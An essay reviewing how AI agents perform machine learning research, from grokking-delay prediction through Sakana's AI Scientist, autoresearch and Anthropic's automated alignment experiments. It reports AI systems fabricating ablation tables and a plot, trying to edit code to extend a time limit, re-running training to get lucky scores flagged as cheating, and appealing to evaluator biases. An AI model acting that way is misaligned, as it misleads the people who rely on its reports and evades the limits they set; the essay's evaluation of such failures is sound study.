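Agents may still be able to acquire research judgment. Carlsmith notes that if people can evaluate a kind of work, developers can train an AI on their evaluations, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to do this well for science in general. There also seems to be a skill to learn. Some object that nobody knows in advance which theories will prove useful, but Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is not a random one. If experienced researchers beat chance, an agent could in principle learn to do so too.

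Getting enough good feedback is the difficult part. Frankle's advice to work on something else came about five years after the lottery ticket paper, a long wait for one training signal. Citations arrive sooner but partly measure fashion, and an agent trained to maximize them might well have concentrated on grokking. Reviewers' opinions arrive faster still, but Carlsmith warns that an AI can learn to appeal to its evaluators' biases.

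On the other hand, human judgment isn't very reliable. Either researchers have written hundreds of papers about edge cases without asking often enough whether the work would be useful, as Jeffares and van der Schaar argue, or these two experienced researchers have misjudged a large part of their own field. Carlsmith notes that experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Agents would therefore have a lower standard to match, although the same disagreement makes it harder to tell whether they have matched it. Experiments are needed to find out how close they come today.

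### Prediction as a partial score

Another response is to turn part of explanation into a scored task. An agent predicts the outcome of training runs it hasn't seen, and a program measures the error.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, show what this might look like. Let V be the squared norm of the weights. Under plain gradient descent with weight decay, once the network has memorized its examples, each step multiplies V by about (1 − ηλ)², where η is the learning rate. So log V falls by about 2ηλ per step. If generalization arrives when V drops from its value at memorization, V_mem, to some threshold V*, then

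delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ).

The constant κ corrects for AdamW, the optimizer they used, which shrinks the weights more slowly. For a one-layer transformer, κ is about 0.24. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a network whose V has to fall tenfold would take 2.3/0.00048, or about 4,800 steps. Halving the weight decay would double the number of steps.

Truong and colleagues set the formula's constants using one combination of settings and then predicted the delay in 26 held-out runs. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. That error is about as low as such a formula could get, since the delay varies by around 20% between runs with identical settings. An agent could hill-climb on this error, and lowering it would be real progress.

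It would still be only part of an explanation. Truong and colleagues measured κ rather than deriving it, and it varies about twofold between architectures. The formula gives an infinite delay when there is no weight decay, yet Kumar and colleagues' network grokked without any. That network used a different optimizer, so the result doesn't refute the law, but it suggests that the law describes only one route to grokking.

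A prediction can also look better than it is. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) predicts the network size needed for grokking from the size at which two measured timescales, one for memorizing and one for generalizing, cross. Over a sweep of weight decays, the predictions tracked the results overall. But only 19 of the 42 combinations in the sweep yielded both a prediction and a result, and the predictions added nothing detectable beyond what the modulus and weight decay already provided. A simple accuracy score would not have shown this, so someone had to think of comparing the predictions against those two settings.

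Interpreting interventions takes similar care. Truong and colleagues froze the norm of the weights, or switched off weight decay, when the model memorized its training data. None of the six runs with these changes grokked, while all three ordinary runs did. Yet Prieto and colleagues got rapid generalization with an optimizer that, by design, hardly changes the norm. Both results may well be right, because Prieto and colleagues used their optimizer from the start of training rather than from memorization onward. But a researcher has to notice the apparent conflict and design the run that would resolve it.

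The choice of test runs matters most. If the held-out runs come from the same sweep as the training runs, agents can score well by interpolating between known settings, and ungrokking would never come up. In a better contest, agents would look for experiments on which two accounts disagree, record both predictions and then run the experiments, which is practical at this scale. But the accounts of grokking are largely verbal. Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't settle whether networks near the critical size should semi-grok, and Kumar and colleagues' doesn't give a delay in steps. Somebody has to turn each account into numerical predictions before a program can compare them, and a good theory could lose because this was done carelessly.

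## Early automated experiments on grokking and other training phenomena

Grokking was one of the first subjects given to an automated research system. The Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic collaborators released The AI Scientist in 2024. The system starts from a small training program and tries to produce a complete research paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested it on three such programs, or templates, in *The AI Scientist*. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise, on simple two-dimensional shapes. Another trains small language models, and the third trains small transformers on the kind of arithmetic where grokking occurs.

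The system ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are long out of date, so its mistakes are weak evidence about today's agents. They are still worth studying because Lu and colleagues printed the system's papers in full, along with the ideas behind them, so anyone can check the conclusions against the tables.

### From template to reviewed paper

The grokking template trains a two-layer transformer on four tasks, with three seeds each. The tasks are addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, and combining two permutations of five objects. Each run trains on half of the examples for 7,500 steps, and the program records when accuracy on the other half reaches 99%. Lu and colleagues thought this template suited open-ended questions, such as what conditions produce grokking, better than the other two templates, where the obvious aim is a better score.

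The system then goes through four steps:

1. The language model reads the template and an archive of earlier ideas, and proposes a new idea with an experimental plan. It rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches an index of published papers to check whether someone has already done it.
2. A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs it up to five times, taking notes after each run and planning the next. If a run crashes or takes more than two hours, Aider gets the error message and tries to fix the code.
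3. Aider writes the paper section by section from its notes. It can't see its own plots.
4. GPT-4o writes five reviews under the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading conference, and combines them into one. For comparison, human reviewers give the average accepted NeurIPS paper a score of about 6.

The system is designed to add the reviews to the archive so that new ideas can build on earlier results. Lu and colleagues skipped this step in their experiments to run the projects in parallel. The system therefore generated about fifty ideas on grokking without access to the results of any of them.

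### Fifty ideas about grokking

Many of the ideas in the run that Lu and colleagues published are sensible, including corrupting some of the training labels, presenting easy examples first, and testing whether a network that has grokked can handle numbers outside its training range.

Idea 24 was to connect grokking with double descent. The plan was to train transformers with one to eight layers and widths from 32 to 512, plot accuracy against the number of weights, and mark how long each size took to grok. Finding grokking on only one side of the double-descent peak would have been a clue about both phenomena. The model rated the idea 9 for novelty, but after searching the literature it marked the idea as not novel, which is the signal to discard it. It also marked an idea about lottery tickets and one about phase transitions as not novel, so the search was a useful check on the model's own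 ratings.

The model rated every idea from 4 to 45 a 9 for interest, despite instructions to be cautious and realistic, so the ratings were almost no help in choosing which of the fifty projects to pursue. Some ideas also overlap. Ideas 15 and 46 both track mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, between layers of the network, and ideas 19 and 32 both briefly raise the learning rate, though at different points in training.

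### What the grokking papers found

One paper compared recipes for setting a network's starting weights. These are some of the average numbers of steps to 99% accuracy:

| Starting weights | Addition | Subtraction | Division | Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 2,363 | 4,720 | 4,200 | not within 7,500 |
| Xavier | 863 | 2,347 | 2,537 | 5,067 |
| Orthogonal | 837 | 1,993 | 1,643 | 4,543 |

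Two other recipes fell between the default and Xavier on every task. The result looks useful, but the paper's conclusion is wrong. According to the abstract, Xavier was consistently the best and orthogonal weights struggled on some tasks, whereas in the table orthogonal weights are fastest on all four. The automated review gave the paper a 5, praised its "rigorous empirical analysis" and missed the contradiction. It also missed an error in the size of the permutation task, which the paper gives as 120 examples. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the task has 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs to combine.

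The paper doesn't explain why the recipes differ. One plausible reason is that they produce weights of different sizes. Kumar and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that grokking depends on how far a network's features move early in training. Rescaling the weights from every recipe to the same overall size would have shown whether size explained the difference. The paper doesn't report weight sizes, and only one of its nine references is about grokking.

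Another paper replaced the template's single learning rate of 0.001 with separate rates of 0.0008 for the embeddings (the layer that turns symbols into vectors), 0.002 for the lower layer and 0.003 for the upper layer. On the three arithmetic tasks, the time to grok fell by 54–56%. On the permutation task, final accuracy rose from 3.59% to 99.95%.

Most of the network was now learning two or three times as fast as before, so the obvious control is a run with one higher rate everywhere, which the paper lacks. It does have an ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, but the results are hard to believe. Three different settings supposedly averaged exactly 7,176.7 steps and ended with the same loss, 0.1648. According to the paper, three of the five permitted runs also went to choosing learning rates, which left at most two for three ablations, unless Aider combined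 several into one run. Lu and colleagues warn that the system sometimes made up an entire ablation table, and had tried to stop this by changing the prompt.

The jump on permutations is also less impressive than it looks. A third paper from the same template used the ordinary settings and reported a final accuracy of 33.93% on that task and an average of 7,347 steps to reach 95% accuracy, both averaged over three seeds. Those figures fit one seed grokking at about step 7,040 and two failing to grok, since the program would have recorded each failure as 7,500 steps. So the runs seem to have stopped just as ordinary networks were starting to generalize, and a few thousand more steps might have removed most of the difference in accuracy.

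The third paper examined whether networks become more compressible when they grok. It counted the weights larger than 0.01, and the count fell at around the time test accuracy rose. This count is uncomfortably close to the prime-counting measure that Jeffares and van der Schaar invented as a warning. Weight decay alone could produce the fall, and the paper has no test to separate that effect from compression that causes generalization. The paper also wrongly describes the article that introduced the Adam optimizer as a study of pruning. Lu and colleagues liked the idea but not the execution, and noticed that the system had hallucinated one of the plots. The automated review gave the paper a 3.

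A fourth paper sped up grokking by altering the training examples, for instance by turning *a* + *b* into *b* + *a*, and reported up to 76% fewer steps on addition. Lu and colleagues thought the experiments seemed generally well executed. However, test data may have leaked into training. Half the pairs were held out for testing, and the swapped version of a training pair is in that half about half the time. Unless the code filters these pairs out, the network trains on part of its test set.

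### What it cost, and how often it failed

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system produced 51 grokking ideas and judged 47 of them novel. It completed experiments for only 25 and wrote a paper on each, for about $250 in total, or $10 per paper. With GPT-4o, it produced only 13 papers for about $300, partly because the model often wrote documents that wouldn't compile. With DeepSeek Coder, a cheap open-weight model, it produced 36 for about $10. No grokking paper from any of the models tested scored above 5.

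These totals seem to leave out hardware. A run of about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, which would cost about $190 at $2 per GPU-hour, although Lu and colleagues think cheaper GPUs would have done nearly as well. The totals also leave out the larger cost of checking the papers. A knowledgeable reader needs an hour or more per paper to find the problems above, and that time would cost more than $10.

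*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist: Bold Claims, Mixed Results, and a Promising Future?* (2025), an independent evaluation, objects that Sakana's published material would lead most readers to think the system was fully functional. Lu and colleagues were more careful in the body of their paper than in its abstract, which announces a new era in scientific discovery. They advise against taking the generated papers at face value and suggest treating them as hints for people to follow up. They put the system at about the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it worked.

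The AI Scientist could fix some practical problems on its own. Lu and colleagues had forgotten to create a results folder in the grokking template, and the system corrected this in every successful run. But when some experiments exceeded the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

### Three papers for a workshop

The later version, which Yamada and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026, can work without a template. It writes its own starting code and then searches a tree of experiments, in which each branch is a modified version of an earlier program. The search has four stages: getting a basic version to work, tuning its settings, carrying out the research plan, and running ablations. Each stage starts from the best program of the previous one. This allows many more attempts than the five runs of 2024, and papers scored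 higher when the system could run more experiments.

With the organizers' permission, Yamada and colleagues tested three AI-generated papers on human reviewers by submitting them to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. The workshop was about the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked, so it suited deep learning science. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI, but not which ones.

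One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6. The organizers said they would very probably have accepted it if Yamada and colleagues had not withdrawn it, as they had planned to do with all three. The other two did not meet the bar for acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so about two of three average papers would have been accepted. One success in three is only weak evidence that these papers were below average, because three average papers would have at most one success about one time in five.

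Yamada and colleagues also picked out the most promising outputs by hand at each stage, checking that the idea fitted the workshop, that the code implemented it and that the formatting was right. They didn't edit the papers, and they point out that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three, only among others and at a higher total cost. Even so, somebody would have had to find those three. Lu and colleagues had also told users of the first version to check by hand that the code did what the paper claimed.

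Yamada and colleagues reviewed the three papers themselves and concluded that one was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions. The common faults they list, such as underdeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations, are much the same as in 2024.

They also found that newer language models produced better papers, which is probably true, but the evidence comes from their automated reviewer. Among conference papers from 2025, the reviewer accepted 83% of those the conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected. It did better than chance overall but no better than a coin toss on rejected papers, which is a serious weakness because most of the papers it is used to judge deserve rejection.

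### Hypotheses that can fail

In 2024, the system gave each idea a plan and three ratings but did not predict the result, so it could describe almost any outcome as a success. In one diffusion paper, for example, it reported an increase in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement".

*Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google and Johns Hopkins University that must state each hypothesis before testing it. The system keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance on a task, with the evidence for each, some candidate solutions and its confidence in each solution. A hypothesis names one problem, one solution, the smallest code change that would test it and the expected improvement. A separate reviewing agent reads the code and rejects edits that change several variables at once, unless one change requires the others, as when a new model needs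 a new learning rate.

The agent scores each hypothesis by dividing its confidence in the solution by one plus the number of times it has already worked on that problem, then picks the highest score. A solution with confidence 0.8 to a problem it has tried three times scores 0.8/4 = 0.2, so the agent would instead pick a solution with confidence 0.5 to a problem it hasn't tried. If the improvement reaches the target, the agent keeps the change and becomes more confident in that solution. Otherwise it undoes the change and becomes less confident.

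This is much closer to how a careful experimenter works, though the rule is crude. If the agent predicts a gain of 2 points and gets 1.5, it treats the hypothesis as false, even though the solution helped. The basic procedure also doesn't repeat tests with new seeds, though Chen and colleagues mention repetition as a possible extension. Ootani's experience with single runs suggests that some of the agent's conclusions would change if the tests were repeated.

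Chen and colleagues tested the agent on 75 past data-science competitions, where it reached medal level in 76% with 48 hours for each, and on improving small language models after their initial training. On a subset of 22 competitions, they also removed parts of the system to see what mattered:

| Version | Share of competitions with a medal |
|---|---|
| No list of problems, only code and scores | 56.1% |
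| List of problems, without evidence | 77.3% |
| List with evidence, never updated | 83.3% |
| Full system | 89.4% |

Most of the gain came from thinking about the task before starting. Updating the list after each experiment, the part that most resembles science, added about six points, or a little over one competition.

The agent's hypotheses can help explain why a model makes errors. In one competition, which asked for programs that convert drawings of molecules into text, the agent suspected that shrinking the images to 224 × 224 pixels was erasing details of the chemical bonds. It cropped the white margins and increased the image size to 384 × 384 pixels, and the average number of wrong characters fell from more than 15 to 4.6. Errors in the part of the text that depends most on those details fell by 42%, which supports the agent's explanation better than the overall improvement does.

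But cropping and resolution are two changes, and either could account for most of the effect. In a competition on breast scans, one hypothesis combined higher resolution with a new loss function meant for a different problem, and the next enlarged the model and doubled the training time. Perhaps the case studies condense several smaller steps, but as presented, they seem to follow the rule about changing one variable only loosely.

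The result closest to a finding about training came from a failed experiment. The agent tried to improve a small model at competition mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but the model learned nothing and the variance of the rewards was exactly zero. The agent concluded that the model was too weak for the method because it never produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. Reinforcement learning can fail this way, and zero variance is consistent with that explanation. But a bug in the program that grades the answers could also produce zero variance, and the case study doesn't describe a check for this, such as trying easier problems.

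All of these explanations are about why one score on one task is low, and none concerns a phenomenon such as grokking. The Pro² format would also rule out some of the best experiments on grokking, because every hypothesis must predict an improvement. The agent could not propose Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking, a collapse in test accuracy. If it somehow ran the experiment, it would record a failure and undo the change. Scoring hypotheses by the accuracy of their predictions would fix this fairly easily.

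## What agents achieve when results can be scored

Pro² tests only hypotheses that predict an improvement. This is much less of a limitation when improvement is the only goal, and agents now run hundreds of experiments on such problems without help. The experiments may not teach anyone anything, because a lower loss can come from a setting that happens to suit one machine rather than from a discovery about training.

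### One file and one number

The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. The goal is to train the best possible small language model in five minutes on one GPU. A person writes instructions in a text file and the agent edits a training program of about 630 lines, as Garry's List explains in *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*. The agent may not change the data or the evaluation code. After each run, it keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it otherwise, then tries something else. According to techntrek's *Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026), the agent completes about 12 runs an hour, or 100 in a night.

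The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. The score doesn't depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so the agent can halve the vocabulary and still compare the result with earlier ones.

According to the blog vibecodehq, one of Karpathy's own runs started from a score of 0.9979 and kept 15 of 83 edits. A larger run on eight GPUs kept 29 of 276. The edits kept in the first run included changes to the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the number of layers and how the model encodes word positions. Any engineer would have tried changing these ordinary settings eventually, and the agent helped by trying them overnight.

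A kept edit also may not improve training on other hardware or in longer runs. Each run is limited to five minutes rather than a fixed number of steps, so an edit can win by making each step faster on that particular GPU, and people with different hardware can't compare their scores. Short runs also favor edits that speed up early learning, and a learning rate that wins after five minutes needs a conversion rule such as μP before it can be used in a large run. A kept edit is at best a hypothesis about larger models, and testing it requires training one.

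The loop can also stop finding improvements. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared autoresearch with a team of nine agents that criticize each other's proposals before running them. Starting from the standard program, the team reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 runs, while autoresearch needed 65. Starting from a program the team had already tuned, the team accepted seven more improvements in 93 runs, while autoresearch found none in 100. Those seven lowered the score by only 0.5% in total, and one was a recalibration of the starting score to allow for noise. Still, the team's first success came from changing the order of two operations inside the attention layers, which autoresearch never proposed.

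### Learning from failed runs

Autoresearch throws away edits that don't help. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, built a system that treats failures as information. Each agent specializes in one part of the training program, such as the optimizer or the data. Before proposing an edit, it reads a shared history of what the others tried, the scores, and the reasons for any crash or broken limit. People set up the system and then left it alone for 1,197 trials on three tasks:

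| Task | Measure | Start | Best | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte for a language model that must fit in 16 megabytes | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | 900 |
| NanoChat-D12 | CORE, a combined score on language tasks (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | 200 |
| CIFAR-10 Airbench96 | Seconds to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy | 26.36 | 25.15 | 97 |

The changes amount to 0.81%, 38.7% and 4.59%. Only 45 of the 1,197 trials produced an improvement that the system kept.

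The NanoChat gain is by far the largest. An agent noticed that some attention layers were using slow GPU code and rewrote them to use faster code. Other agents used the time this saved to train on more text. The biggest single jump, more than half of the total gain, came when an agent increased the amount of training text. So the agents learned something useful about the software, then confirmed the already known result that a model does better with more training. In the image task, part of the speed-up came from skipping accuracy checks that were only used for logging.

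Some failures led to sensible follow-up. One Parameter Golf edit improved the score but exceeded the size limit by 2,056 bytes, so a later agent freed up space elsewhere to make it fit. By the end of the run, though, the gains were probably too small to mean much. For example, the best score improved from 1.072251 to 1.072246, a difference that a new seed could probably reverse.

To test whether the shared history mattered, Ning and colleagues ran 200 trials of Parameter Golf without it. The agents found 3 improvements, none of them in the last 125 trials, compared with 16 in the first 200 trials with the history. The difference is large, though it comes from only one run of each kind, and the ten-minute limit on evaluation explains at least part of it. The best program was already close to that limit. Agents without the history didn't know this, and 61.5% of their trials ran over, compared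 with 19% of trials with the history. A warning in the instructions might have closed much of the gap.

Ning and colleagues report that the agents combined and repaired known techniques but proposed nothing as structurally new as the original transformer. They also expect such agent loops to work better on questions whose answers can be checked automatically than on questions where the evidence is a matter of opinion.

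### Simple search does surprisingly well

Much of the work on research agents goes into designing more sophisticated search strategies. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps by comparing six strategies that used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. The comparison covered 18 machine learning tasks, such as protecting the privacy of training data or learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. Each strategy ran three times on every task, for a total of 324 runs of 100 experiments each. At the end, the researchers tested the program with the best validation result once on held-out data.

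The score is the improvement over the starting program divided by the measure's full range, so raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.1. Autoresearch's keep-or-undo rule averaged 0.192. The tree search from the later version of The AI Scientist, the most elaborate of the six methods, averaged 0.193. The original AI Scientist, which pursues a list of separate ideas, averaged 0.132.

These averages depend heavily on a few tasks. On one privacy task, autoresearch scored 0.575 and the original AI Scientist scored 0.008, which accounts for just over half of the gap between their averages. The systems that nearly tied for the top average also had opposite strengths. Autoresearch did best on tasks where small edits often help, and poorly on tasks where most edits achieve nothing and progress needs a different approach. On one image task, it scored 0.003, while the tree search scored 0.113.

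Zou and colleagues therefore built a seventh strategy that starts like autoresearch and branches out when progress stalls. Its average score of 0.208 was the highest of the seven, but scores from repeated attempts at the same task sometimes varied by much more than its lead over the next-best strategy. Neither the number of tokens a run used nor the variety of its solutions predicted success.

This result adds knowledge rather than improving a score, but the knowledge is about agents, not deep learning, and people designed the comparison that produced it. The simple loop does worst on tasks where most attempts achieve nothing, and explaining a deep learning phenomenon like grokking probably resembles those tasks.

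### Architecture or tuning?

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) argues, against a common complaint, that agents do more than adjust settings. It draws on 10,469 experiments on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose pretrained networks to turn video frames into features, smaller networks to combine the frames over time, and ordinary training settings.

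Li grouped the runs by architecture, meaning the combination of the two networks, and calculated

η² = variation between the groups' average scores / total variation in scores.

Architecture accounted for 94% of the variation in scores across the 838 runs suitable for this analysis (η² = 0.94), and settings accounted for the other 6%.

The 94% figure doesn't support the title, because it describes the available networks rather than the agents. Some of the networks were much worse than others, so a researcher picking at random would also find that architecture mattered most. In Li's check on a second dataset, 31 runs used random choices instead of an agent, and architecture still accounted for 75% of the variation. The 94% also depends on how often the agents used each architecture, and it falls to 50% with ten runs from every group. Most of the effect comes from one decision, which is to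 use V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, instead of one pretrained on still images. Among runs that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of the second network explained only 3.5% of the variation.

A comparison with random search is more relevant. After 50 runs, the agents' best average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks collisions above harmless clips) was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. But Li counted the agents' 50 runs from late in the project, after the agents had seen thousands of results, while the random search started from nothing. Li also appears to be connected with Orze, the software that ran the experiments.

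Four bugs distorted the project's results until people found them. One made the program ignore the agents' choice of loss function, so for a time the agents were comparing loss functions that the program never used. Because of another, 8,730 runs were scored on contaminated test data. As people fixed the bugs over three days, the best score rose in jumps from 0.848 to 0.925. The agents were good at repairing crashes, with 52 of 64 fixes working the first time, but these bugs didn't cause crashes. Li estimates that about 8,975 runs had silently used the wrong configuration.

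*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested invention more directly. Each of its 140 tasks lets an agent change only one component, such as an optimizer, and then tests the change in at least three settings. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, scored 36.0, while the best existing human methods scored 42.6. Several models did better when asked to tune a method than to invent one. In five language-model tasks, agents could also choose the size and length of their trial runs within a fixed budget, and four of the five models did worse when given this choice. That is discouraging, since deciding what a small experiment can reveal about a large model is a central skill in deep learning science. However, much stronger models have come out since and may well do better.

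### Ten alignment failures

The strongest results come from alignment. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to use weak models as teachers for stronger ones, since people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner then gave agents a wider range of problems. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each one, they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that had plenty of room to improve.

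The agents' score starts from the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves on each benchmark:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents then take the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 1% of three gaps scores 19%, though the ordinary average is 54%. If the score on any benchmark fails to improve, the total is zero.

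Five agents, each running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They began with a literature survey that four other agents had prepared. For every method, an agent had to write a short paper explaining the idea before seeing any results. Another model read the code and rejected it if it differed from the paper, used benchmark data, or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and shared the score with the others.

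The agents improved all ten behaviors, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. For each behavior, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also usually helped in Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents difficult conversations and grades the responses. These tests are much better evidence than autoresearch's score because they measure whether the behavior changed in situations the agents weren't optimizing for.

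The methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. This is encouraging, but the increase is small compared with *Tensor Programs V*, which transferred learning rates to a model about 170 times as large.

A monitor found cheating in only 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of those, the agent had retrained the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. None of the 39 methods became a reported result.

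### The comparison with human researchers

For seven of the ten behaviors, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People had to submit their ideas without trying them, while the agents could test a method, see the score and adjust. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, whereas people submitted only about four ideas per behavior, and Chen and colleagues tested each with three seeds.

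Anthropic's chart for deception makes the gap look even larger. It shows 85% for the agents and 20% for people, but the 20% is the average of the human proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal scored somewhere above 60%, even though its inventor never got to run it.

The agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best of about four untested human ideas. If they tested 150 methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, that was about 20 attempts with feedback. Their advantage was in the number of attempts, which cost very little, and the result doesn't suggest that their individual ideas were better than people's. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the GPUs. One human idea cost up to $1,200, because the researchers earned $150 an hour.

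The best evidence that agents don't need human direction comes from a separate test, in which Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. One idea per run may have provided too little variety, so in another test, on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), they gave each of the five agents a different human idea. This didn't help either. The agents' methods were more varied at first, but the extra variety was gone within about 20 attempts.

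This result deserves weight because it doesn't depend on the unfair comparison between tested and untested ideas. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's suggestion for where to start seems to help the agents little. One reason may be that the agents would have found a similar idea anyway. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method were both versions of training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives without pressure.

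But people still supplied most of the direction. They chose the ten behaviors and the benchmarks, decided what would count as cheating, and wrote most of the literature that the agents read at the start of every run. The agents relied heavily on that literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used one published technique. Chen and colleagues also point out that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

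### When a better score means a better model

When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains mostly didn't carry over to others. In a test on hidden instructions, a team of agents found a method that closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark it was given. On two others the same method closed 2% and −12%, so on one of them the model got worse. In similar tests on jailbreaks, almost none of the improvement carried over to other benchmarks.

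Even with several benchmarks, the agents' last gains in benchmark score may have been worth little. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods targeting deception by score and audited a few of them with Petri, where lower scores are better. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. For hidden instructions, the middle method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked method 2.1. The audits covered only four methods for each behavior, so they are only weak evidence that the agents could have stopped much earlier.

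The winning methods probably also made the model worse at following instructions. Its instruction-following score fell for all ten behaviors, in several cases by around 10 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The agents had to preserve the model's general abilities, but the check only caught drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points.

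A stricter check can change which method counts as best. In a separate week-long experiment, agents tried to improve ten behaviors at once in a model with 32 billion weights. Their highest-scoring method reached 48 but failed the check because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed scored 21.6.

These problems also affect the most ambitious experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet brought the model to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. A weaker model that could reliably improve a stronger one would be very useful, but this experiment had no independent test like the one for the small models, because the same Petri audit guided the search and supplied the final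 score.

The project's clearest finding is about sycophancy. Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents' success came from the training data or the training objective by rerunning the search with restrictions. When the agents could build any data but could only train the model to imitate good answers, they closed 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one more kind of objective, in which the model learns to match the probabilities it would assign under better conditions, raised this to 18.7%. With no restrictions, they closed 26.4%. So for this behavior and this model, the objective seems to matter much more than the data, though each figure comes from a single search. The agents had tried well over a hundred methods without establishing this, since their score didn't reward it. People had to ask the question and design the comparison before the agents ran the experiments.

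## What agents achieve when the research question is open

Anthropic's agents worked on failures and benchmarks that people had chosen. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left much more of the thinking to the agents. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both.

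They call this method a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up or remember the answer, because it isn't online or in the model's training data. The graders have spent months on the same question. Both human papers were submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had $3,000 of model credits, rented GPUs, its own computer with web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could start subagents, which are copies of the model with their own instructions. One subagent reviewed drafts under the NeurIPS guidelines and saw only the finished PDF. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

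### Why not use peer review?

Another way to test AI-written research is to send it to reviewers who don't know which papers an AI wrote, as Yamada and colleagues did with their workshop papers. Kirgis and colleagues think this is a weak test. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Both figures can be true because if each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and only 12 or 13 are the same, about 25 papers get one acceptance and one rejection.

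Luck matters more when papers cost almost nothing to produce. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one in, and it can announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections. Yamada and colleagues did disclose all three of their submissions. Reviewers also have only a few hours per paper, and NeurIPS doesn't expect them to verify every line.

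Even though review decisions are noisy, a developer who submitted fifty papers and published every decision would get a reasonable estimate of the acceptance rate. But that would take up a lot of reviewers' time, and a high acceptance rate wouldn't show that the findings were correct.

### The two research questions

One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behavior that language models show. Fine-tuning a model on cheerful text changes its weights. Subtracting the original weights, w₀, from the new ones gives a direction, d_cheerful. After doing the same for formality, a researcher can build a model with the weights

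w = w₀ + a·d_cheerful + b·d_formal,

where *a* and *b* set the strength of each trait. The human authors wanted to know whether a model's persona can be treated as a position in a space of such traits. The agent had to find a way of shifting traits by changing weights, test whether the traits are independent and can be combined, and check whether they affect some behavior it hadn't trained for. The main existing alternative, activation steering, leaves the weights alone and alters the network's internal signals while it runs.

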